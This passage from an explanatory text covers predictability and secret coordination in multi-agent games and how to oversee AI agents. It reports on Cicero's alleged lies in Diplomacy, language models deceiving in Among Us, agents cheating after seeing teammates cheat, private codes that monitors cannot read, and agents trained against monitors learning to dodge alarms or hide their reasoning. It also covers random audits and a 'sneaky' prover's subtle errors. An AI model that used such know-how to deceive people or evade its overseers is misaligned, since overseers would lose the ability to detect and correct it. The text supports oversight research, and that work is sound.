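In the first experiment, Alice moves around a five-by-five grid, and the goal is either the top left or the top right corner. From the middle of the bottom row, both corners are six steps away, whether she goes up or sideways first. With a positive β, she learns to go sideways at once, so her first step reveals the goal. With a negative β, she learns to go up as far as she can before turning.

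As with the delivery robot, an action that reveals more is harder to predict. The Alice who hides her goal starts by going up whatever the goal is, so Bob can predict those steps with certainty but learns nothing from them. If the Alice who reveals her goal always goes left for one corner and right for the other, Bob has one bit of uncertainty about her first step, and seeing that step tells him her goal. A penalty for revealing the goal can therefore make an agent's next action easier to predict.

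Strouse and colleagues then trained Bobs to reach the goal themselves by watching Alice. They trained five Alices for each value of β and ten Bobs for each Alice, and kept the best Bob. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when she revealed it. When β was zero, his results fell in between, closer to those with the revealing Alice.

Hiding the goal did not disadvantage Alice in the grid. In a second game, she had to pick up a key before opening one of two doors. Each of the nearest keys opened only one door, so picking one up revealed her goal. A master key opened both doors but required a longer route. With a negative β, Alice learned to fetch the master key about half of the time. Bob reached the door before her, or at the same time, in much less than half of these games, but he did so in nearly all games when β was zero or positive.

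Alice knew in advance whether Bob was a friend or a rival, but agents often have to find this out. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) studies agents that may or may not share goals, such as foragers who collect different fruits. Each agent sees a noisy cue to its partner's goals and must decide whether to cooperate or work alone for a smaller reward. Training an agent to predict its partner's actions helped more when the cue revealed less about the partner's goals.

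### Why teammates need a secret

Even an agent that knows which observers are its allies may be unable to inform them without also informing its rivals, because β applies to every observer. An ally and a rival who see the same action and know the same things learn the same amount from it. For the ally to learn more, it needs to know something that the rival does not.

Suppose a passer and a runner attack against one defender. The passer throws left or right, the runner goes left or right, and the defender guards one side, all at the same moment. The pass succeeds only if both attackers choose the same side and the defender chooses the other. If the passer throws left with probability p and the runner independently goes left with probability q, a defender who knows these probabilities can hold the attackers' chance of success to

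min[pq, (1 − p)(1 − q)],

which is never more than 1/4. If the attackers instead agree to follow one secret coin toss, they always choose the same side, and the defender can only guess which.

| How the attackers choose | Defender's uncertainty about the pair, in bits | Passer's uncertainty about the runner, in bits | Chance of success against the best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same side every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
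| A separate coin each | 2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| One coin that the defender can't see | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| One coin that the defender can see | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attackers do best when they share a source of randomness that the defender can't access, even though this gives them less randomness than two separate coins would.

The example also shows why the minimax theorem does not hold for a team whose members randomize separately. With separate coins, the attackers can guarantee only 1/4. But a defender who must commit first can't keep them below 1/2, because they can both pick whichever side the defender guards less. The two values are equal only if the attackers act as a single player, which a shared secret coin allows. Two programs can get such a coin by seeding their random-number generators with the same secret number, although an opponent who learned the number could predict every move.

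A secret coin can also hide the meaning of a message that a rival can see. Suppose Alice signals "left" or "right" to an ally, and they agree to swap the meanings whenever the coin lands tails. The ally learns one bit from each signal, but a rival who does not know how the coin landed learns nothing.

### Partners in card games

In the card game dou dizhu, two players called peasants cooperate against a landlord, who starts with more cards. The peasants can communicate only through the cards they play, which the landlord also sees. Because each player holds a different hand, a peasant can still infer something from their partner's play that the landlord cannot.

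Sokota and colleagues trained Ataraxos for this game by self-play, as they had for Stratego. It beat the two leading earlier programs, PerfectDou and DouZero, in tests where one program played the landlord and the other played both peasants, with each peasant choosing its moves separately. Each Ataraxos peasant was therefore always partnered with another copy of Ataraxos. The results show that these peasants work well together against a strong landlord, but the tests didn't measure whether an unfamiliar player could follow their play.

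The rules of contract bridge restrict secret codes. Before playing their cards, two partnerships hold an auction in which partners use bids to describe their hands to each other. The laws of duplicate bridge, the version used in tournaments, require partners to disclose what they have agreed their bids mean. An opponent may ask about a bid, and the bidder's partner normally has to explain it. Players may still make a misleading bid if their partner has no more reason to expect it than the opponents do.

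These bridge laws let opponents know what a pair's bids mean, but not which cards the pair holds. In the early 1980s, the mathematician Peter Winkler described methods in which two partners use a fact they can both deduce from their own hands, such as which of them holds a certain ace, to decide what later bids mean. Opponents who know the whole convention may still be unable to decode the bids. Bridge organizations have restricted such methods.

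A program that learned to bid by self-play could not comply with the disclosure rule until its developers had worked out what its bids meant.

### Self-play in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and the first to control 18 wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. A player can rarely advance far without support from another player's units, and a supporting order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports. The attacker therefore has to share the move with the ally in advance and should hide it from the player under attack. Only one player can win outright, so alliances often end in betrayal.

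Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play, without any human games, for the version of Diplomacy in which players can't talk. They first tried a two-player version, where there is nobody to ally with, and DORA averaged 78% of the points against top human players after a correction for luck. An opponent trained specifically to beat DORA still won about 86% to 90% of games.

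The results were different in the seven-player game. Each player's score is a share of the total, so a player as good as the other six should average one seventh, or 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games.

| One player | The other six | Score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Copies of SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | Copies of DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | Copies of DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
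| DORA from the other run | Copies of the first DORA | 3.2% |

The last two rows resemble the cross-play failures in Hanabi. Either of two allies can attack a third player while the other supports the attack, and both arrangements work as long as the allies expect the same one. Separate training runs can settle on different arrangements, and so can people.

Diplomacy is zero-sum, but like six-player poker, it has more than two players, so the minimax theorem's guarantee does not apply. Any two of the seven players can gain together at the expense of the other five, and in doing so they face the same coordination problem as partners in a cooperative game.

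### Staying close to human play

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) introduced a method called piKL for keeping a program's play compatible with people's. It starts with an anchor policy τ, which imitates recorded human games. When planning a move, it assumes that each player i wants to maximize

Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ),

where uᵢ is the expected reward and λ sets how much it costs to depart from human play. This is the same kind of regularization that stabilized self-play in Stratego, except that the reference policy there was random. If Q(a) is the estimated value of action a, the best policy is

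π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people choose order X 90% of the time and order Y 10% of the time, but Y would raise the player's expected score by two percentage points. piKL chooses Y 12% of the time with λ = 0.1, 45% of the time with λ = 0.01, and almost always with λ = 0.001. A small λ therefore preserves human habits only where the choice hardly affects the expected score.

In Diplomacy, piKL with λ = 0.001 scored higher than planning without the anchor and predicted people's moves better. With λ = 0.1, it predicted people's moves as accurately as the imitation policy did and played much better.

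Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) built this method into self-play in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Their program, Diplodocus, models players as differing in how closely they follow human habits, so it draws λ from a range of values when predicting their moves. It uses a low λ for its own moves, except on the first turn, when a higher λ makes its openings more varied and more like people's.

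The researchers tested four programs in a tournament with 62 people. Each of the 200 games had one program and six people, all anonymous. The ranks in the table are out of the 43 participants, including programs, that played at least five games.

| Program | Training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play, stronger pull toward human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play, weaker pull | 26% | 3 |
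| BRBot | Best response to an imitation of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 or 4 points, so the results don't establish that Diplodocus is better than the best human players or BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is less likely to be due to chance. DORA's 13% is close to an average player's score, although DORA dominates the two-player version.

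Three experts reviewed some of the games without knowing which program was which. They criticized DORA for attacking its only ally and for repeatedly expecting a neighbour not to attack. One of them noted that BRBot signalled to every other player that it wanted to cooperate, so none of them could learn from the signal whether BRBot would ally with them.

The same expert most wanted Diplodocus-Low as an ally, partly because it was "quite predictable in what motivates it to change alliances," but added that this predictability could make it exploitable. The other two experts also preferred a version of Diplodocus as an ally, though they disagreed about which version cooperated well.

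### Cicero's private messages

In the full game, players negotiate in private messages between moves. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, presents Cicero, which combines piKL planning with a language model trained on messages from human games. In 2022 Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know they were facing a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

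Cicero first plans a move for itself and one for the player it is writing to. Its language model then writes a message that fits both moves. Because the message reflects the move Cicero plans to make, allies can coordinate with it. But an honest message to an enemy could reveal which territory Cicero is about to attack.

The designers therefore added a filter. For each possible message, Cicero predicts how the other players would respond and discards the message if those responses would make its intended move less valuable. In a test on 127 situations, experts preferred messages that passed the filter over rejected ones 62% of the time. Private messages let Cicero tell an ally about a plan without telling the target, which it could not do with a move that everyone sees.

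### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners." According to *we need to talk about cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one member of the team also implied that Cicero could not deliberately deceive.

*AI Deception* (2023), a survey by Park and colleagues, disagreed, calling Cicero "an expert liar" and describing games in which it betrayed other players. The most serious charge was that Cicero had planned in advance to build a fake alliance with one player to trick them.

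The two sides are partly making different claims. "Largely honest" describes how often Cicero told the truth, so a few striking lies would disprove only the stronger claim that it could not deceive. Cicero's design also leaves room for misleading messages, because it recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message and then plays the latest plan. A promise can therefore be true when Cicero makes it and false by the end of the turn. Its designers acknowledge that it sometimes sent messages that contradicted its plans, and the filter meant to catch these found 65% of them in a test.

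*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured Cicero's honesty in two dozen new games with people. The study counted a broken commitment whenever a player promised an order and did not submit it, whatever the reason. It also asked the human players to mark their own lies. Cicero won nearly every game, although it was less deceptive and less persuasive than people. The software that extracted promises from messages made mistakes, so the exact rates of broken commitments are uncertain.

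These results support the claim that Cicero was more honest than its human opponents, but they don't show that Park and colleagues misread the games they examined. Whether Cicero lied or changed its plan makes little immediate difference to an ally who has sent units to support a promised move that never comes, because the ally predicted wrongly in both cases.

Cicero's success may not have come from its messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games of Diplomacy between copies of Cicero, some of which could send messages. Copies that sent meaningful messages gained at most 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random ones, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Messages could matter more in games with people, who react to them differently.

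The people in these games could reliably identify Cicero. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) reports that they lied to it more once they recognized it as an AI. Being recognizable can therefore put an agent at a disadvantage, even if it mostly keeps its word.

### Reciprocity and predictable responses

Promises matter less if players can reward and punish each other over time. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. In a single round, a player always earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

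When a game is repeated, the prospect of retaliation can outweigh the immediate gain from defecting (Baumann, 2022, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*). A player using tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Retaliation deters defection only if the other player can foresee it, so it seems to require a predictable player.

But the player does not have to be completely predictable. Suppose a player always cooperates after the partner cooperates and cooperates with probability q after the partner defects. Tit-for-tat is the case where q is 0. In a long game, the partner's average payoffs per round are as follows.

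| Partner's plan | q = 0 | q = 1/3 | q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Always defect | 1 | 2.33 | 3 |
| Alternate between the two | 2.5 | 3 | 3.25 |

The partner can't do better than steady cooperation as long as q, the probability that the agent forgives a defection, is at most 1/3. At q = 1/3, the partner has 0.918 bits of uncertainty about how the agent will respond to a defection. The partner still cooperates because it knows that defecting makes the agent less likely to cooperate in the next round, even though it can't be sure what the agent will do. Baumann notes that forgiving versions of tit-for-tat can do better than the strict version because a single defection doesn't set off a long exchange of retaliation.

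This kind of player also risks little if others learn its rule. A patient partner who learns the rule in the table can do no better than cooperate, so the player can reveal it to both allies and rivals. In matching pennies, by contrast, an opponent who learns that a player favours heads can exploit this.

### Learning to reciprocate

Agents that learn independently often end up defecting, because each treats the other as a fixed part of its surroundings and finds that defecting brings more reward. Researchers have tried to prevent this by having agents take account of how others learn. Baumann added a planning agent that gives the players extra rewards and penalties. It chooses these by calculating how they will change the players' next learning step. The players learned to cooperate in games where they would otherwise have defected, and in some of these games they kept cooperating after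 Baumann switched the planning agent off.

Other methods let an agent shape its partner's learning by calculating how its own behaviour will affect the partner's next update. To do this, the agent must assume it knows the partner's learning rule. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can learn to cooperate without this calculation or assumption if they train with sufficiently varied partners.

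The agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each used a sequence model, a network that chooses each action based on the whole history of the game so far. An agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple programs, which cooperated with a randomly chosen probability for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of partner it was facing.

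Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other, and Weis and colleagues used separate experiments to trace how this happened. Agents trained with the varied programs learned to identify a partner's strategy during the game and adapt to it. This made them vulnerable to extortion. A new agent trained against one of them learned to steer it into cooperating on unfair terms and took the larger share of the reward. When two extorting agents then trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, until both mostly cooperated.

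Agents ended up defecting when they did not need to work out who their partner was. This happened when they trained only with other learning agents, and also when they trained with the full mixture of partners but received a description of their partner at the start of each game. An agent with this description no longer had to adapt to its partner's behavior, so its partner had less to gain by trying to influence it.

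An agent that adapts predictably is easy for its partner to exploit, but its predictability also lets the partner influence it toward cooperation. When both agents adapt predictably, neither can keep exploiting the other. The evidence comes from small networks in a game with two actions. Weis and colleagues only suggest that the same process could work in large language models, which also adapt to what they have seen in a conversation.

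### Language models trained and tested in games

Researchers have also begun to train language models through competitive games. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), used a game based on Among Us, in which crew members try to identify an impostor by talking to one another. They trained the models to infer the impostor from the discussion and rewarded messages for their influence on the other players. The models learned to accuse suspects and offer evidence, and crews trained this way won about twice as often as crews trained with standard reinforcement learning. The shared goal gave speakers a reason to be informative, as in experiments with invented languages, although this game also had an opponent.

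Skills learned in competition can transfer to other tasks. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu, Guertler and colleagues trained a small language model by self-play on Kuhn poker, and its scores on tests of mathematics and general reasoning improved by more than 8%. These tests didn't measure whether a model that has learned to bluff at poker becomes more deceptive in other tasks.

In *Among Us* (2025), Golechha and Garriga-Alonso measured deception by having 18 existing language models play a text version of the game of that name. Models that had undergone reinforcement learning tended to be much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. Most had not trained on games of this kind, so the result does not show that competitive training was responsible. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, using examples unrelated to the game. Given one deceptive and one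 honest statement, the classifiers scored the deceptive one higher more than 95% of the time. Someone who can inspect a model may therefore be able to detect a lie that fools the other players.

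## What this means for overseeing agents trained in mixed settings

An agent trained with both allies and rivals may randomize its actions so that rivals can't anticipate them, and may share codes with its allies that nobody else can read. An overseer can test for both behaviors. But if the agent loses reward whenever a monitor catches it, the monitor becomes one of its opponents. Most of the evidence comes from games and small experiments, so it only partly applies to deployed agents.

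### Testing frequencies

A single test of an agent that randomizes shows only one of the actions it might take. If the agent takes a harmful action 1% of the time in some situation, the probability that the action never appears in n independent tests of that situation is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.37 for 100 tests and 0.05 for 300.

| How often the agent takes the action | Chance that 100 tests miss it | Chance that 300 tests miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
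|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00003 | Practically 0 | 29 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.05 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 0.9999 | 0.9997 | About 3 million |

An overseer who sees no harmful action in n tests can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/n. A change in the rate is harder to detect. In 300 tests, an agent with a 1% rate takes the action three times on average, and an agent with a 2% rate takes it six times, but the first agent still has about an 8% chance of taking it six or more times.

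Rare actions matter because deployed systems act often. A one-in-a-million action would occur about a thousand times in a billion requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce an unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of queries grew, so they could forecast risks for up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested.

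Searching directly for failures can also help, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability. An exact answer can require a very large number of samples. For *PosteriorBench* (2026), a test of methods for finding rare behaviours, researchers drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from a small language model.

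The calculation in the table also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Repeating one prompt doesn't ensure either. In Foster's matching-pennies experiment, Gemma 4 gave the same answer all 40 times to 65 of 72 versions of the prompt, so the other 39 replies to each of those versions added little. But asking each version only once can miss behaviour that varies between replies. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses to each prompt from four models. For between 23% and 88% of prompts, depending on the model and the behaviour, the behaviour appeared in some responses but not others. Even ten samples would miss a behaviour that occurs in 1% of responses about nine times out of ten. An overseer therefore needs many versions of the prompt and many samples of each.

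Testing an agent in one setting, however many times, can't show what it will do in another. Vaid's agents, for example, rarely cheated alone but usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat and have the result accepted. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* gives a medical example in which even perfect data about past behaviour is not enough. An AI system has learned exactly how well two treatments work, and doctors now want to use it for patients whose blood pressure has been changed by another drug. Two internal models of the disease fit everything the observer has seen. Under one, the first treatment succeeds in 20% of the new patients and the second in 80%. Under the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. The observer can't tell which model the system has learned, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose. The paper proves that an observer is more likely to be able to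 rule out some choices if the new condition was already common in the old data.

### What the weights and the seed add

In simple cases, an overseer with access to an agent's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, doesn't need to sample its behavior. If a policy network outputs a probability for each move, the overseer can enter a situation and read off a 1% chance of a particular move. This is harder for a language model that reasons before it acts, because the probability of its final action is a sum over all the lines of reasoning it might produce, which are too many to list. In one example from Kortukov and colleagues, a response that began "Okay, so I need to" had a 70% chance of ending in compliance with a request, while one that began "Alright, so I need to" had a 40% chance.

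Access to the weights still makes sampling more efficient. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal representations to judge which unfinished responses were most likely to end in a rare failure, then drew more of their samples from those. This gave more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling. Outside testers often can't do the same with commercial models. Foster notes that the providers of the three commercial models in his study don't disclose the weights or the full sampling settings.

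The same weights, input and random seed produce the same action, provided the software repeats its calculations exactly. An overseer with the seed can therefore run a copy of the agent to see its next action in advance, or replay an incident afterwards. In the decomposition of entropy, the seed becomes part of S, and the term for dice falls to zero. The overseer has to keep the seed secret from the agent's rivals for as long as the agent uses it.

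Using the same seed across runs also helps to identify what causes an agent's behaviour. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) ran language-model agents on pairs of tasks that shared a seed and differed in one fact, such as a line of policy that decided whether an action was authorized. Any difference in behaviour within a pair therefore came from that fact.

Even with an agent's weights and random seed, an overseer can predict only what the agent will do in a known situation. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) point out in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* that access to the policy is not enough to calculate later actions, because those actions depend on situations that have not happened yet.

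### Looking for private codes

Agents that work well with their own copies may be using a code that a monitor can't read. Overseers can check for this with cross-play, which replaces one team member with an agent from a separate training run. If the team's score collapses, as it often did in Hanabi, the original members probably relied on something the replacement had not learned.

Testing an agent with one unfamiliar partner is not enough. If training is equally likely to settle on either of two codes, as in Cat and Dog, a partner from another run has the same code as the agent half the time, and the test misses the problem. With five partners from independent runs, the chance that all of them share its code falls to 1/32, or about 3%.

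The swap can also produce misleading failures and misleading passes. Agents may fail with new partners only because the situations are unfamiliar, as in Overcooked. A team may pass because all the partners came from the same algorithm and learned the same code, as Other-Play agents did in Hanabi. An overseer should therefore include partners trained by other methods and, if people will have to read the messages, some human partners. This is particularly difficult for deployed agents built on one language model, because separately prompted copies are not independent training runs.

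Another test compares the agents' performance with a literal baseline, which is what they could have achieved if their messages carried only their stated content. Fukushima and colleagues do this for Hanabi with their convention gap. A lasting gap can show that messages carried extra information, but the lack of one does not prove that they carried none.

This baseline exists because Hanabi has 50 known cards and a short list of legal hints. Overseers of language-model agents can't calculate what an English sentence literally conveys as precisely, so they have to experiment instead. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests replaying episodes under altered conditions and checking whether agents still coordinate when an auditor disturbs or removes some of their communication. If rewording a message without changing its meaning disrupts the coordination,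 the wording probably mattered. If the agents still coordinate, they may not have needed the message, as when copies of one model all choose the first name on a list.

An overseer could also require agents to explain their codes, as the laws of bridge do for bids. The explanation is useful only if someone checks it, for example by using it to predict what the receiving agent will do next.

### Forecasting from inside the agent

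Chung and colleagues tested whether an agent's internal calculations could help predict its actions. They trained four agents on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. Two, MuZero and Thinker, planned by trying out moves in a learned model of the game. DRC had no such model but behaved as if it planned, and IMPALA did not plan. The researchers then used a separate network to predict each agent's next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right.

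Prediction accuracy for MuZero was 40% when the predictor was given only the current position and action, and 87% when it was also given MuZero's plan. The agents always took their most probable action, so the prediction errors did not come from random choices. For DRC and IMPALA, access to the activations (the values inside the network as it runs) improved predictions only moderately.

The researchers also predicted the behaviour of DRC and IMPALA by running them in a learned simulation of the puzzle. When the simulation was accurate, this worked better than predicting the behaviour of MuZero and Thinker from their plans. When they made the simulation less accurate, for example by shrinking it or adding chance to the puzzle, action predictions from simulation generally lost more accuracy than those from plans. Deployed agents usually face a world that nobody can simulate well, so this comparison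 favours agents that produce explicit plans.

In another experiment, the researchers painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it within five moves. The activations of DRC and IMPALA did not help with this prediction, probably because the blue square had no effect on the reward, so representing it would not have helped the agents earn more. Overseers may likewise find little in an agent's internal state about side effects that matter to people but not to its training objective.

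Bush, Chung and colleagues later found plans in DRC too. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they trained linear probes, very simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to predict where the agent would move and push boxes. When they altered these plans, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly, so the probes had found something the agent used. But a correctly read plan can still give a wrong forecast, because the agent may later revise it. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes a level where a similar agent first planned to move a box down and right, then changed the plan and did something else.

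The same limits appear in language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used small probes to read upcoming moves from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B in a navigation task. The probes identified the next move 66% of the time, against 25% by chance, but the next five moves only about 7% of the time, against 0.1% by chance. Kortukov and colleagues' probes identified which of two behaviours was more likely while the model was still reasoning, with 64% to 91% accuracy.

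Fayyazi and colleagues tested forecasts of a more serious event, an agent taking an action it wasn't authorized to take. They measured accuracy as the chance that a violation received a higher score than a case without one, so guessing would score 0.5. A linear readout of the agent's activations scored 0.58 just after the agent had read the fact that settled whether the action was allowed, and 0.94 just before it acted. By then, monitors that read the agent's text did as well or slightly better. In these tests, access to the activations gave a small advantage early on and none once the agent had written out its plan.

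Even a score of 0.94 leaves many false alarms when violations are rare. The final readout flagged 84% to 98% of violations and 7% to 14% of comparable authorized actions. If 20 of every 1,000 actions were violations, a readout that flagged 90% of violations and 10% of authorized actions would flag 18 violations and 98 authorized actions. Only about 16% of its alarms would be correct. An overseer could use such a forecast to decide what to examine, but not to conclude that an agent has broken a rule.

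### The overseer as a player

If the agent's behaviour can depend on how the overseer checks it, the two are playing what economists call an inspection game. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes the standard version, in which citizens decide whether to commit a crime and inspectors decide whether to look. For example, an agent might gain 2 points by breaking a rule and lose 10 if caught, while the overseer loses 1 point by inspecting and gains 4 by catching a violation.

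| | Overseer inspects | Overseer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks the rule | Agent −8, overseer 3 | Agent 2, overseer 0 |
| Agent complies | Agent 0, overseer −1 | Agent 0, overseer 0 |

As in matching pennies, no pair of pure strategies is stable. If the overseer always inspects, the agent complies, and the inspections become a waste. If the overseer stops, the agent breaks the rule. Let y be the probability of an inspection and x the probability of a violation. Each side is indifferent when

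2 − 10y = 0 and 4x − 1 = 0,

so the overseer inspects 20% of the time and the agent breaks the rule 25% of the time.

In this model, a harsher penalty lets the overseer inspect less often but does not change the rate of violations. Doubling the penalty to 20 halves the rate of inspections to 10%. This happens because the agent's payoffs determine the overseer's mix, just as the sponsor's prize for Even changed only Odd's mix.

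The overseer in the table gains only by catching violations. A real overseer would rather have no violations, and can prevent them by committing to a high enough inspection rate. If the overseer inspects a random 30% of tasks whatever happens, a violation earns the agent 2 − 3 = −1 on average, and an agent that responds to these payoffs always complies. The overseer then loses 0.3 per task on inspections that find nothing, and has to keep inspecting despite the temptation to stop.

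The inspections must also be hard to predict. Inspecting the first three of every ten tasks also covers 30% of the work, but an agent that has learned the schedule can safely break the rule in the other seven. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* recommends random audits so that agents don't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) gives the example of an organization that commits to inspecting a random 10% of the code modules that pass a first check. In its model, however, no contract of this kind is the best one, because the buyer can keep getting closer to the ideal by making payments larger and less likely, though the contract eventually becomes impractical.

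Audits deter a learned agent only if their results affect its behaviour. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "incentive" only where the training signal makes an action more probable, without assuming that the agent reasons about punishment. An agent whose weights no longer change will not learn from a penalty, but random audits can still detect what it does. If the overseer inspects a random 30% of tasks, an agent that breaks a rule in ten tasks has about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of escaping inspection on all ten.

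Learning may not settle at the equilibrium either. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's model, large populations whose members imitate success circle around the equilibrium, as the learners in matching pennies do. In small populations, chance eventually ends the cycle, and a high penalty makes it more likely to end with no crime. Penalties can therefore still help in small populations, but the model describes people imitating their neighbours, and the result may not hold for training neural networks.

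Agarwal and colleagues applied the inspection game to language models by training one model to solve programming problems and another to audit its answers. In their analysis too, stronger penalties reduce the incentive to audit, and the usual equilibrium is mixed and the learners do not converge to it, so they added a program that keeps adjusting both models' rewards. With a seven-billion-parameter model, this reduced hallucinations (plausible but wrong answers) by as much as 52% compared with the best alternative they tested. This supports adjusting incentives during training, at least for tasks like programming, where trainers can find out which answers were wrong.

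### Training an agent against its monitor

Developers may be tempted to use a monitor's alarms as a training signal. Suppose the agent maximizes

expected task reward − c · P(alarm),

where c is the penalty for an alarm. The agent can reduce the penalty by behaving better or by behaving badly in a way that the monitor misses, and the objective rewards both equally. If the monitor also trains to catch the agent, each gains on this term when the other loses. An agent that shares every other goal with its overseer now has a competitive objective against the monitor. Fayyazi and colleagues cite 2025 research which found that optimizing a model against a monitor of its reasoning makes that reasoning harder to interpret.

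After training in which a monitor's alarms affect the reward, a low alarm rate is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was before. An overseer can keep a second monitor whose alarms never affect the reward and check whether the two still agree. But if developers repeatedly discard the agents that the second monitor flags, they again select for agents that avoid alarms, though less strongly.

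### Training for readability

A developer can instead reward an agent for work that others can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They use "legible" to mean easy to check for mistakes, which differs from its meaning in robotics. A large language model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged whether they were correct.

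The researchers rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect solutions in its sneaky role. They alternated between training the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds and training the prover against the new verifier. The verifier therefore had both a partner and an opponent, and the opponent gave it practice at spotting mistakes, which purely cooperative training does not provide.

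The researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, to test whether people could check the results. When the prover was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimized ones. With the new training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as they had judged the original model's.

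This reduced the prover's accuracy gain to half of what training for correctness alone had brought. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the prover's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% after training for correctness alone. They proposed training one model, the solver, only for correctness and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that a verifier can check. The translator must keep the solver's answer and loses reward for making a wrong answer convincing.

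| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Same solver with a translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained by a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues' | 22.3% |

The translator removed almost all of the accuracy loss. The last row probably overstates how much accuracy the older method loses in general, because Kim and Lee used small models and did not let the prover reason before writing its proof. They also did not test the translator with people, so they have shown that it preserves accuracy but not that it helps a human overseer.

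This kind of training shows how readable work can mislead. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. Its early solutions often contained several obvious errors, while later ones could be correct except for one sentence that it had turned into the wrong equation. In a pilot study, people became worse at spotting the incorrect solutions, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that the study had design flaws. They also acknowledge that pressure on a model's working could lead it to hide its intentions. Readers can check the answer using a clear solution, but that solution need not describe how the model reached the answer.

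The verifier also improved. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack verifiers from different rounds, and the attacks generally took longer against later verifiers. When the verifier was one hundredth of the prover's size, no attack on a verifier from after the initial round succeeded within the 8,000 training steps allowed. Verifiers one thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable for several rounds. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust in the main form of training, and one that was ten thousand times smaller made training unstable, although poorly chosen settings might explain both failures.

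This works well for school mathematics, where every training problem has a known solution. It is weaker for an agent that negotiates contracts or manages a project, since there may be no one who knows which of its proposals were sound. Resisting the attacks used in the experiment also doesn't guarantee resistance to others, as the defended Go programs showed. Separating the solver from the translator avoids putting pressure on the solver's reasoning, so an overseer can still examine that reasoning for signs of what the translated solution leaves out.
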